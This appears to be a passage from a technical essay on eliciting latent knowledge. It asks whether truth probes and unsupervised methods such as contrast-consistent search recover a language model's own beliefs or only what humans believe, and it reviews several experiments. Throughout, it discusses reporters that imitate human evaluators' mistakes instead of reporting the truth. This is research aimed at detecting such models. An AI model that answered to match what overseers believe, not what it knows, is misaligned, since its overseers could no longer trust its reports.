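Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. The proof compares an agent that aims to give the most probable answer with one that aims to match the evaluator. Both aims call for the same answers in training, so either agent can earn the highest score. If training doesn't favor one robustly capable agent over another, it may produce the one that matches the evaluator.

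Training is "indifferent" between two agents, in the technical sense used here, if it might produce either of them as far as the developers know. The theorem would therefore still apply to a training method that strongly favours honesty if the developers could not rule out the other outcome. Odds of 2^48 to one against the simulator would be good enough for almost any purpose, but they would not rule it out with certainty.

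The theorems also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This leaves out the translation problem that made honesty difficult in the Game of Life, so a real system could be harder to train than the theorems imply.

### Choosing by more than behaviour

A method that takes simplicity into account can fall outside Theorem 5.2. Suppose two reporters both score perfectly, but the one that reads the truth direction is 12 bits long and the one that simulates a human is 60. A rule that always keeps the shorter reporter will keep the honest one. Developers who know the lengths can predict this, so the rule is not indifferent and the theorem does not apply. The theorem also does not apply to a rule that inspects which activations a reporter uses, as long as the two reporters use different ones.

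Theorem 5.1 has no condition about indifference, but it applies only to agents that earn the highest possible score. With a penalty on complexity, training can keep a reporter that scores slightly lower because it doesn't copy human mistakes, as when the honest reporter's 48-bit lead outweighs seven wrong labels. Such a reporter is not robustly capable in the theorem's sense, so it can be honest without contradicting the theorem.

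When the theorems don't apply, training can produce an honest reporter, but the rule might still select the wrong one. If a human-belief feature also takes 12 bits to specify, keeping the shorter reporter results in a tie, and training again fails to separate the two. If that feature takes 10 bits, the rule will reliably select the simulator.

Rules that inspect a reporter's internals can go wrong in similar ways. Christiano and colleagues considered favouring reporters that rely on early steps in the predictor's computation. The direct reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond is, while the simulator seems to need the finished footage. This rule could fail if a robber first rigs the camera to show an undisturbed room and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. The predictor can then compute what the viewer will believe before it computes whether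 the diamond is stolen. A reporter that has learned to answer as early as possible might use that predicted belief and report that the diamond is safe.

The Alignment Research Center's review of prize entries contains more examples. Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes but the footage doesn't. A plain human simulator would fail this test because it uses only the footage, but a modified one could pass by using the internal state to choose randomly among stories that fit the footage. Other entrants wanted to penalize any reporter that could easily be turned into a good predictor of human behaviour. A simulator could avoid this penalty if its workings were too scrambled for anything else to reuse.

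Both counterexamples require human simulation to be much simpler than honest translation, so that it remains the simpler option after the randomizing or scrambling. If the direction along which the model stores truth takes 12 bits to specify, that requirement is not met, and rules that fail in general might work. The Center also looks for the worst case, so a counterexample counts even if the predictor it describes is unlikely to exist. Its review therefore gives little reason to think that these rules would fail on the language models people actually train. For those models, the outcome depends on whether they store a feature for what humans believe, and on how prominent that feature is compared with any record of their own beliefs.

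## Why might the direction encode what humans believe instead?

Two arguments suggest that a truth probe will pick up human belief. The first is that models are trained on text in which people write what they believe. The second concerns how researchers find the direction, and it would apply even if the model stored truth and human belief separately.

### Truth reaches the page through belief

Someone who believes that goldfish forget everything within seconds may write that they do. Goldfish can remember things for months, but that fact affects what the person writes only if it changes what they believe.

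Write *T* for whether a claim is true, *B* for whether the writer believes it, and *X* for the text. If truth affects text only through belief, then

P(X | B, T) = P(X | B).

Once you know what the writer believes, finding out whether the belief is true doesn't change the probability of any text. Statisticians say that the text is conditionally independent of truth, given belief.

Even when a writer's beliefs are unknown, a claim's truth can still be a good predictor of whether the writer affirms it, because people are usually right about everyday matters. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, half are true, and people believe 450 of the true ones and 50 of the false ones. Writers affirm 98% of the claims they believe and 2% of those they don't. They therefore affirm 88% of the true claims (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02) and 12% of the false ones.

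| What the model knows | Uncertainty about whether the writer affirms the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 bits |
| Whether the claim is true | 0.52 bits |
| Whether the writer believes it | 0.14 bits |
| Both | 0.14 bits |

Knowing the truth removes about half the uncertainty, so a model without better information would benefit from tracking it. But a model that already represents what the writer believes gains nothing from also tracking the truth. The usefulness argument, that true statements tend to follow one another, doesn't settle whether the direction encodes truth or belief, because statements that a writer believes also tend to follow one another.

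Burns himself guessed in 2022 that the language models of the time represented roughly what a human would say is true, and nothing more. He was not surprised that they had features that correlate with truth on questions people can answer, since such features should help them represent what people would think or say. He expected more capable future models to represent their own view as well, but they would presumably keep the feature for what a human would say if they still learned by predicting human text.

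### Measurements, outcomes and later events

The equation fails for text that depends on the truth even when human beliefs stay fixed. For example, a weather station logs the actual temperature regardless of what forecasters believed, and a program that everyone thought was correct can still crash and print an error message.

Later events are a subtler exception. A journalist who reports a surprising election result believes it by the time of writing, so the report still reflects the journalist's own belief. But the model may have been trained only on earlier text, in which everyone expected the other candidate to win. To predict the report, it has to predict what the journalist will come to believe, which depends on how people voted. Burns imagined a similar case, in which a model is trained to predict news articles from their publication dates. If it became very good at predicting future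 news, it would in an important sense have a better picture of the world than people do.

Suppose that 5% of the texts in the example above include a measurement that settles the claim. A model that knows only what people believe will be right about the measurement 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A model that also knows the truth has none. Averaged over all the texts, knowing the truth removes about 0.02 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.86 for knowing the belief.

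That is a small reward, and it may not be enough, because many other features compete for a large model's capacity.

A model could have another reason to compute truth, even if the equation has no exceptions. The equation takes the writer's beliefs as given, but a real model has to estimate them. The easiest way to predict what an accountant will believe a column of figures adds up to is to add it up. A model could therefore compute the truth as a step towards estimating belief, but it only has this reason to do so where people tend to get the answer right.

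### Does a base model contain anything but human simulators?

Some people think the argument from training data settles the question for base models, which have learned only to predict text. In *All of RogerDearnaley's Comments + Replies*, on the Alignment Forum, RogerDearnaley argues that such models learn to simulate the human processes that produce text, and concludes that "all you're going to find are human-simulators." On this view, a base model has no knowledge of its own for a direct reporter to report. The nearest thing would be an estimate of overall human opinion on a question, before the model adjusts it for the kind of person writing. RogerDearnaley would look for this estimate about halfway through the layers.

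"Human" here includes a team of authors and editors, the community behind a Wikipedia page, and a fictional character as a human author would portray them.

Another commenter replied that a model trained to predict people can still learn a concept of reality, because that concept helps it predict them. In the commenter's example, a mother bakes cookies, and the father eats them all without the children knowing. The children go into the kitchen for the cookies, believing they are still there, and the model has to continue the story. GPT-4 wrote that the children find none. The commenter argued that it is simpler for a model to keep one picture of reality, and to treat each lie, story or hypothesis as a small departure from it, than to learn a separate reality for every speaker.

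The cookie example shows that a model can separate the facts of a story from its characters' beliefs, but not from the author's beliefs, because the author knows where the cookies went. To do that, the model would have to infer something that no author knew. Suppose a ship's log records a landing at high tide, but a tide table puts high tide on that date six hours later. Neither author knew of the conflict, but a model trained on both documents could infer that the log is wrong. That inference would also help it predict a historian's later correction.

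RogerDearnaley accepted a version of this point, agreeing that a large enough model could discover something whether or not any human already has, if the training text contains enough evidence for it and it helps with prediction. The strong claim that a base model can hold nothing beyond human opinion therefore fails. But RogerDearnaley still doubted that a model would store truths and common beliefs in ways that are easy to tell apart, since it also needs to know things like Catholic theology and vampire lore.

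The claim also covers only base models. Most models that people use have had further training, some of which rewards results that don't depend on what anyone believes, such as whether a program passes its tests. RogerDearnaley allowed that something like a model's own latent knowledge might arise when further training gives it a consistent kind of persona, but questioned whether even then there would be a single agent with one well-defined set of knowledge to elicit.

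### Every mixture gets full marks

Even if the model stores truth and human belief separately, a researcher still has to find the representation of truth, and ordinary training data may not help.

Suppose a model stores two numbers for each statement. The first is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is positive if people think the statement is true and negative if they think it is false, and it is further from zero the more firmly they think so. A probe classifies the statement as true if a weighted sum of the two numbers is positive. If people are right about every training statement, the two numbers have the same sign for each one, so the probe classifies them all correctly with any positive weights, or with either number alone.

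Suppose we next test the probe on 100 statements that people are wrong about, with the strength of their belief spread evenly between 0 and 2. Truth and belief now point to opposite answers, so the probe is right only if its weight on truth is greater than its weight on belief times the strength of the belief.

| Weight on truth : weight on belief | Accuracy in training | Correct answers out of 100 where people are wrong |
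|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 3 : 2 | 100% | 75 |
| 1 : 1 | 100% | 50 |
| 1 : 2 | 100% | 25 |
| 0 : 1 | 100% | 0 |

Testing on held-out statements of the same kind as the training data would not expose the problem, because every probe in the table would score 100% on those too.

The mix of truth and belief in the probe depends on how strongly each feature affects the activations. Suppose truth moves the activations by 1 unit along one axis and belief moves them by 1.5 units along a perpendicular axis. Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones gives a probe that weights truth and belief in the ratio 1 to 1.5. On a statement that people are wrong about, truth contributes 1 × 1 = 1 and belief contributes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 in the opposite direction, so the probe's output matches belief. Collecting more uncontroversial statements would only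 measure the same mix more precisely.

Besides ordinary human belief, a probe might recover the knowledge of some entity that the model is simulating, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out in a December 2023 forum post. That entity could agree with human raters most of the time, but it need not be human. A very capable model might simulate an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong only about the point in question, because imagining what would follow if you were wrong is a useful way to reason.

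The obvious remedy is to train on statements where truth and belief differ, but someone has to know the right labels. Common misconceptions separate truth from popular belief, but the experts who supply the labels believe the correct answer, so a probe that tracks expert belief would still score perfectly. Other confounds create the same need for data that separates them from truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) call for training data that breaks the correlation between truth and the concepts that usually go with it.

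### The standard case for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (Conference on Language Modeling, 2024) assembled the best-known evidence that language models represent truth along a direction. They wrote simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated statements and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". They also used three less tidy collections by other researchers, the largest with 31,960 statements. They tested the versions of LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

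First they looked for the activations that affect whether the model calls a statement true. They gave the model a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked whether it was true. Then they replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing the activations over the end of the statement and its full stop pushed the model's answer towards "TRUE", so they searched there for a truth direction.

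If a probe has found truth rather than something specific to its training topic, it should also work on other topics. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested them on the statements about Spanish words. In the 13B and 70B models, the probes were more than 95% accurate with each of three fitting methods. Probes that had found only a feature of number comparisons would be very unlikely to reach that accuracy.

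To test whether the direction tracks likely text, they also trained probes on text that was neither true nor false and ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes separated true from false statements well on the Spanish words, where truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95), but did worse than chance on some collections where likely statements tend to be false. The model must therefore represent something relevant to truth beyond how plausible the text is.

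Finally, Marks and Tegmark tested whether changing the activations changed the model's answer. They gave the model two labelled examples, then a statement about a Spanish word, and asked whether the statement was true. They added the truth direction while the model read false statements and subtracted it while the model read true ones, then measured the effect on the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Suppose this difference averages +0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones. If adding the direction raises the average for false statements to +0.5, the effect is (0.5 + 0.8)/(0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 0.81. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model treats false statements just as it treats true ones. These are the results for the 13B model, with directions found by subtracting averages.

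| Statements used to find the direction | Making false statements look true | Making true statements look false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The direction therefore affects the model's output, and it worked on statements about Spanish words even though it came from statements about cities. The last row is puzzling because the probe for likely text classified statements poorly, yet its direction had a large effect. Marks and Tegmark could only suggest that the close link between truth and probability in the Spanish statements might explain this.

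A feature that encodes what humans believe would pass all of these tests, so none of them distinguishes it from a feature that encodes truth. People are right about Spanish words and about which of two numbers is larger, so a human-belief feature would transfer from one topic to the other. It would also affect the model's answers, since a model that has just read two correctly labelled examples could predict the next label from what a person would think. Marks and Tegmark name both "commonly believed" and "verifiable" as features that their statements cannot separate from truth.

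### Negation, a confound that researchers could remove

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had already shown that a probe can easily learn the wrong thing. They tested two existing kinds of probe, including the one by Burns and colleagues. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version of the paper, gives the model as LLaMA 30b. The probes failed to generalize in very basic ways, such as from affirmative statements to statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that such methods are unlikely to work even if language models have beliefs.

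Bürger and colleagues answered the empirical half of this criticism in *Truth is Universal* (2024) by finding two directions where earlier researchers had looked for one. A general truth direction points from false to true for all statements. A polarity-sensitive direction does so only for affirmative statements and points from true to false for negated ones.

The arithmetic is the same as for truth and human belief. Suppose the general feature has size 1 and the polarity-sensitive one has size 1.5. A probe trained only on affirmative statements combines the two, and each adds or subtracts the square of its size. A true affirmative statement scores 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, so the probe correctly classifies it as true. A true negated statement scores 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so the probe wrongly classifies it as false. If the training data contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the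 polarity-sensitive part cancels out of the averages and only the general direction remains.

*Truth is Universal* uses this finding to build a classifier that was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate at detecting more complex, realistic lies. The same pair of directions appeared in models of different families and sizes. Marks and Tegmark saw something similar in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations separated along the opposite one. The two directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they lined up.

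This weakens the claim that truth probes only pick up surface features. It was possible because anyone can add "not" to a statement and know the new label. But negation doesn't distinguish truth from human belief, so the general direction could still represent what people believe.

### The answer the model is about to give

Another possibility is that the probe detects how strongly the model favours an answer, and researchers mistake this for truth because models usually favour correct answers.

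The control for likely text doesn't rule this out, because negation separates truth from the probability of the text but not from the answer the model would give. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but likely as a string of words, and a model asked to label it would still answer "FALSE".

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for this reading in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. A model can express the same answer in many ways, for instance by solving a maths problem by different methods. They call all the continuations that give a particular answer that answer's "basin", and the total probability of those continuations its "mass". They hypothesise that linear directions in the activations track these masses, and that a direction appears to represent correctness only because correct answers tend to have more mass.

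To test this, they separated whether an answer is correct from how much probability the model assigns it. They trained one set of probes on pairs in which the model gave the correct answer a much higher probability, and another on pairs in which it gave the wrong answer a much higher probability. The labels were accurate in both cases. They compared both sets with a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. In all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets, the first set beat the baseline and the second did worse than it.

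They also trained probes using only pairs of wrong answers. The probes learned to predict which answer in each pair the model preferred. These probes still picked out correct answers to new questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions.

| Model | Baseline | Probe trained only on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% |
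| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% |

Interventions followed the same pattern. Yu and colleagues added a fixed direction, built by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, to Gemma-3-4B. This favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong.

These results are strong evidence that the probes track the model rather than the labels, but weaker evidence that they track the model's answers rather than its beliefs. When a model strongly prefers a wrong answer, it may well believe that answer. A belief probe trained on such pairs would learn its direction backwards and fail on new questions, as the second set of probes did. The wrong-answer result is also consistent with belief, since a model can find one wrong answer more credible than another. Most of the experiments also used fixed lists of possible answers, and mass is harder to measure when a model can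 answer freely.

The difference between a model's answer and its belief is crucial for eliciting latent knowledge, because a probe that only recovers the model's preferred answer gives a researcher little that they couldn't get by asking. In a base model, the preferred answer is also a prediction of what some writer would say, so the view that a probe recovers this answer is close to the view that it recovers what humans believe. To show that a probe does more, researchers need cases where the model gives one answer and represents another. Joshi and colleagues' invented arithmetic is a small example, because their probes could recover the true answer from the activations even when the equation named an author who would get it wrong.

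## What do unsupervised methods find when no label says which feature is truth?

Training on labelled data rewards a probe for reproducing people's mistakes, and a method that uses no labels avoids this. It also doesn't require people to know the answers, so Burns hoped that such methods would keep working once models know more than their supervisors.

Without labels, a researcher needs some other property to identify truth. Burns and colleagues chose logical consistency, meaning that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear-cut question. They argued that few other features in a language model were likely to be consistent in this way. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations that has this consistency.

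### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

The method starts with the model's activations for a set of contrast pairs, in which each question is completed once with "yes" and once with "no". It then subtracts the average "yes" activation from each "yes" activation, and does the same for "no", to remove the effect of the last word.

Without this subtraction, the search could return a probe that detects only the last word. That probe could give every "yes" text a score of 1 and every "no" text a score of 0. Its scores would be perfectly consistent, but it would answer "yes" to everything.

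The probe itself is an ordinary linear probe, with scores between 0 and 1. Write p⁺ for the score of the "yes" text and p⁻ for the score of the "no" text. Training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss over all the pairs, where the loss for one pair is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The other part, the confidence term, is small only if the probe gives at least one of the two texts a score near 0.

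| Scores | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Inconsistent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Consistent, with the answer reversed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A probe trained on the consistency term alone could get a perfect loss by scoring every text 0.5, and one trained on the confidence term alone could do so by scoring every text 0.

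To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The consistent pair in the table gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which looks like a "yes". The last row has the same loss but gives 0.15. A probe trained on this loss can therefore sort the questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group has the answer "yes".

Burns and colleagues chose between the two assignments of true and false by testing both and keeping the more accurate one. This uses the test labels, though only for a single binary choice. It also slightly inflates the reported accuracy. Random guessing on 400 questions would score about 52% on average if the better assignment were kept.

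They also describe a way to tell without labels which group contains the true statements. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Baghdad is in China" in opposite groups. One of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the group where the probe puts that joined statement is the false group. This works only if the model also represents the truth of joined statements.

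### What it gained over asking

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They used six models but left T0 out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8% |
| Asking the model, with a threshold that balances its two answers | 67.2% |
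| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2% |
| Linear probe trained on labels | 83.7% |

The method was 4 points more accurate than the better way of asking the model, and its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt.

In his 2022 reply to Burns, Christiano estimated that the method closed about half the gap between asking the model and training a probe on labels. That estimate is a little generous, since the method closed 40% of the gap from plain asking (8.4 of 20.9 points) and 24% of the gap from balanced asking (4.0 of 16.5). Christiano was also unsure what the gap measures. A probe trained on labels learns the task as well as which answers are right, so part of its lead may come from learning the task rather than from finding knowledge the other methods missed.

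He was not surprised that an unsupervised probe could match the model's answers, since a model should represent something close to what it is about to output. Cases where the probe does much better than the output are more informative. In one, Burns and colleagues tested DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, on product reviews. They put the word "positive" or "negative" before the review instead of after it, so the model's output at the end of the text had little to do with the answer. The output still gave 71.6% accuracy, but contrast-consistent search reached 93.7%.

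They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the extra text may have confused the model's output, and the gap is weak evidence that the model knew better than it answered. Most of the other models were hardly affected.

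The probe evidently recovers information that the output doesn't show, but it is less clear that consistency is what finds it. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. PCA doesn't use consistency or confidence, yet it still averaged 70.1% accuracy, about one percentage point less than the full method. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the contrast pairs and from truth being prominent among the differences within them. If something else were more prominent, both methods might find that instead.

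### Any yes-or-no feature can get a perfect loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss itself does nothing to favour truth. Take any feature h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and let the probe give the "yes" text the score h and the "no" text the score 1 − h. The two terms of the loss are then

- consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
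- confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

The loss is zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe's answer to every question is h.

For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. "Are cats mammals?" has 14, so the probe outputs "yes". "Is snow white?" has 11, so the probe outputs "no". The probe is perfectly consistent and confident on both questions.

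A further theorem covers probes that are not perfect. Take any probe and any other way of answering the questions. Wherever the two disagree, replace both of the probe's scores with 1 minus the score, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The new probe gives the other answers and has the same loss as before. (This requires a small correction to the confidence term, which in its original form rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1.)

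These results show that the loss allows such probes, but not that training will find them. A model may not represent whether a text has an even number of letters in a way that a linear probe could read. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any division of 600 training questions into two groups, though such a fit would be useless on new questions. But the probes that Burns and colleagues trained only on product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so they had found something that the model represents for many kinds of question.

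Which feature a probe finds therefore depends on the learner's inductive biases, meaning whatever makes it settle on one solution when several fit equally well. These could include the prompt, the training procedure and how the model stores its features. These biases might still favour truth, but that has to be tested, because logical consistency alone doesn't establish it.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

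Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens in practice by adding competing features to the prompts. They worked mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained 50 probes for each method from different random starting points.

In the simplest experiment, each prompt contained a film review followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Every unsupervised method's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA sorted the prompts mostly by the random word, and many contrast-consistent probes separated them by that word with 100% accuracy.

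Both texts in a pair end with the same random word, so a probe that detected only the word would give them the same score and have a high loss. To sort pairs by the word, the probe has to give high scores to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and low scores to the other two combinations. No weighted sum of a feature for the sentiment label and a feature for the random word can do that, so the model must already have a feature for the combination.

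Truth has the same structure in this task, because the statement that a review is positive is true if the label "positive" matches the review. Contrast-consistent search finds a match between the label and something else in the text, but its loss does not determine what that something is.

A real dataset is unlikely to contain "Banana" by accident, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it said that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar result with T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions.

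They acknowledge that the probes may not represent Alice's beliefs at all, and could instead detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in the sentence about Alice. The prompt also states that everyone copies her, so the model should predict that the next speaker will agree with her, and the probes may have found that prediction.

The third experiment removed the matching words. The model had to choose the topic of a short text from two options, after reading examples of Alice doing the same. Alice was an anti-capitalist who answered correctly unless the topic was a company, in which case she deliberately chose the wrong option. The prompt did not include her answer to the final question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes answered as Alice would, wrong about companies and right about most other topics. The other probes, which differed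 only in their random starting point, gave the correct topic. PCA was usually accurate too, although the activations visibly separated company texts from the rest.

Alice's opinions are more relevant than the word "Banana" to the debate about human belief because they obey the same logic as the truth: if she thinks a review is positive, she doesn't think it is negative. Stricter logical tests might rule out random words, but they would not rule out a coherent person's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that Burns's plan to list the truth-like features and pick out the right one would work, because they expect language models to have too many features for what various people believe.

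The probes that followed the anti-capitalist Alice are also a small example of the human simulator. Someone who tested them only on animals, albums and films would have found them accurate and had no warning that they would follow Alice on companies.

Still, all these prompts mention Alice, and most describe how she answers. The experiments show that an opinion can be more prominent than the truth when the prompt draws attention to it, but they don't show that a general human-belief feature is more prominent when the prompt mentions nobody's opinion.

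Farquhar and colleagues came closer to that case in an experiment with ordinary prompts. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, the probes did poorly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt but better when the prompt told the model to take each question literally and avoid common myths. Farquhar and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that the probes read the model's knowledge, since such instructions shouldn't change what a model knows. But Burns and colleagues had already warned that their method needs a model that is actively evaluating whether the text is true. An instruction to avoid myths may well prompt the model to do so, which could improve the probes' results without changing what the model knows.

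On the topic task, every unsupervised method performed at chance with T5-11B, even though a probe trained on labels could solve it. The activations contained the information in linear form, but it was not prominent enough for the unsupervised methods to find.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to replace logical consistency with a more demanding property: the model can predict each label from all the others. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a complete set of labels with this property, without using a probe, then trains the model on those labels.

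Suppose the dataset contains four proposed solutions to maths problems, each with a label. The method hides one label, shows the model the other three solutions with their labels as worked examples, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for each label in turn and adds up the logarithms of the four probabilities. The closer the total is to zero, the better the model can predict each label from the others. The probabilities in this example are invented.

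| Labels | Probability of each label, given the other three | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions "true", wrong ones "false" | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.42 |
| The same, with one label changed | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | −3.37 |
| Everything "true" | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.21 |

Changing one label lowers the score because the labels no longer follow a single concept the model has learned. But labelling everything "true" gives the best score, so Wen and colleagues add simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be true.

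Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one gradually. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the current labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total score improves. Early in the search it also keeps some changes that make the score worse, so it can recover from a bad start.

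Wen and colleagues compared models trained on these labels with models trained on the benchmarks' reference labels or human annotators' labels. They also ran contrast-consistent search on three of the four tasks.

| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Reference labels | Human labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
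| Recognising misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | – |

Wen and colleagues thought these results looked too good to be true, so they copied the data into a new file without labels and ran the method again to make sure they had not accidentally trained on the answers. They also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

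The four tasks differ in what they show about truth and human belief. In Alpaca, the correct answer is the majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one person. The method's advantage there means it predicted the consensus better than single annotators did, which a good simulator of human judgment would also do.

The blog task's answers don't depend on the annotators' opinions, since the bloggers gave their own gender. Five annotators got only about 60% right, so the method drew out an ability that they lacked. But people mostly can't tell a blogger's gender from a post, rather than sharing a false belief about it that the model would have to overcome.

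TruthfulQA is the most relevant benchmark because its false answers are often ones that many people believe. At 90.9% accuracy, the labels can hardly have followed popular opinion, but they could have followed expert opinion, which agrees with the benchmark. Wen and colleagues also could not check whether the Llama models had seen the benchmark in pretraining, because the training text is not public.

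The method has the same weakness as the probes, because it finds whatever concept is most natural to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because nothing about judging poems suggests that preference. What people believe would be a much more natural concept for the model to use. Labels that all followed human belief would also predict one another well, even on questions where people are wrong, and would not mark two contradictory answers as true.

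### Data without the usual advantages

Standard benchmarks may hide this weakness. In most of them, truth is the most prominent difference between the examples, true and false items are equally common, and every question has an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets without these advantages. They tested contrast-consistent search, PCA, probes trained on easy labelled questions, and several prompting methods. They also tested bootstrapping, in which the model labels the data repeatedly, using its labels from each round as examples for the next. Bootstrapping is related to internal coherence maximization, which they did not test, but needs less compute.

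The first of these challenges used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B saw a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem and had to judge which was better. In the "sycophancy" version, the prompt also attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. In other versions, one solution had altered punctuation or a different tense.

| Feature added to the maths problems | Change in accuracy for most methods |
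|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | A fall of more than 10 percentage points |
| Altered punctuation | Within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most prominent of these features. That fits the experiments with Alice, and it extends the problem to methods that don't use contrast pairs. But some of the fall may have a more innocent explanation. A professor's answer is normally good evidence, so a small model that is unsure of the solution might really change its belief. A probe could then track that belief faithfully and still lose accuracy.

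LIAR is a collection of political statements that naturally vary in both factual correctness and political leaning, with a separate label for each. The two labels are uncorrelated, so a method cannot get one right by following the other. When the prompt was about leaning, every method's answers agreed more with the leaning labels than with the correctness labels, as they should. But all methods except ensembles of PCA probes still agreed more with the leaning labels when the prompt was about factual correctness.

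This is the clearest case in which an unsupervised method finds a feature of people's opinions instead of truth without a character in the prompt to draw attention to it. But a probe that sorts statements into left and right has found which political side a statement is on, which may not be what most people think is true. An 8-billion-parameter model may also not know whether many of these statements are accurate, which would leave little truth for a probe to find.

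Imbalanced data should make truth a less prominent feature, because subtracting the average activations of the "yes" texts then removes some of the variance due to truth. Suppose the truth feature contributes +1 to the activations of a true text and −1 to those of a false one. If half the claims in the training data are correct, the "yes" texts average 0, and subtracting that average changes nothing. If 90% are correct, they average 0.8, so subtracting leaves 0.2 for the correct claims and −1.8 for the others, and the variance due to truth falls from 1 to 0.36. If all the claims are correct, subtracting the average removes truth completely.

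Contrast-consistent search and PCA did perform much worse on GSM8K when all the training solutions were correct. But when all the solutions were wrong, they did at least as well as on balanced data. By the same argument, their performance should have dropped just as much, so the argument is missing something about how real models store truth.

For the last challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the political claims. They measured this with the share of the total variance in scores that comes from variation among the maths solutions:

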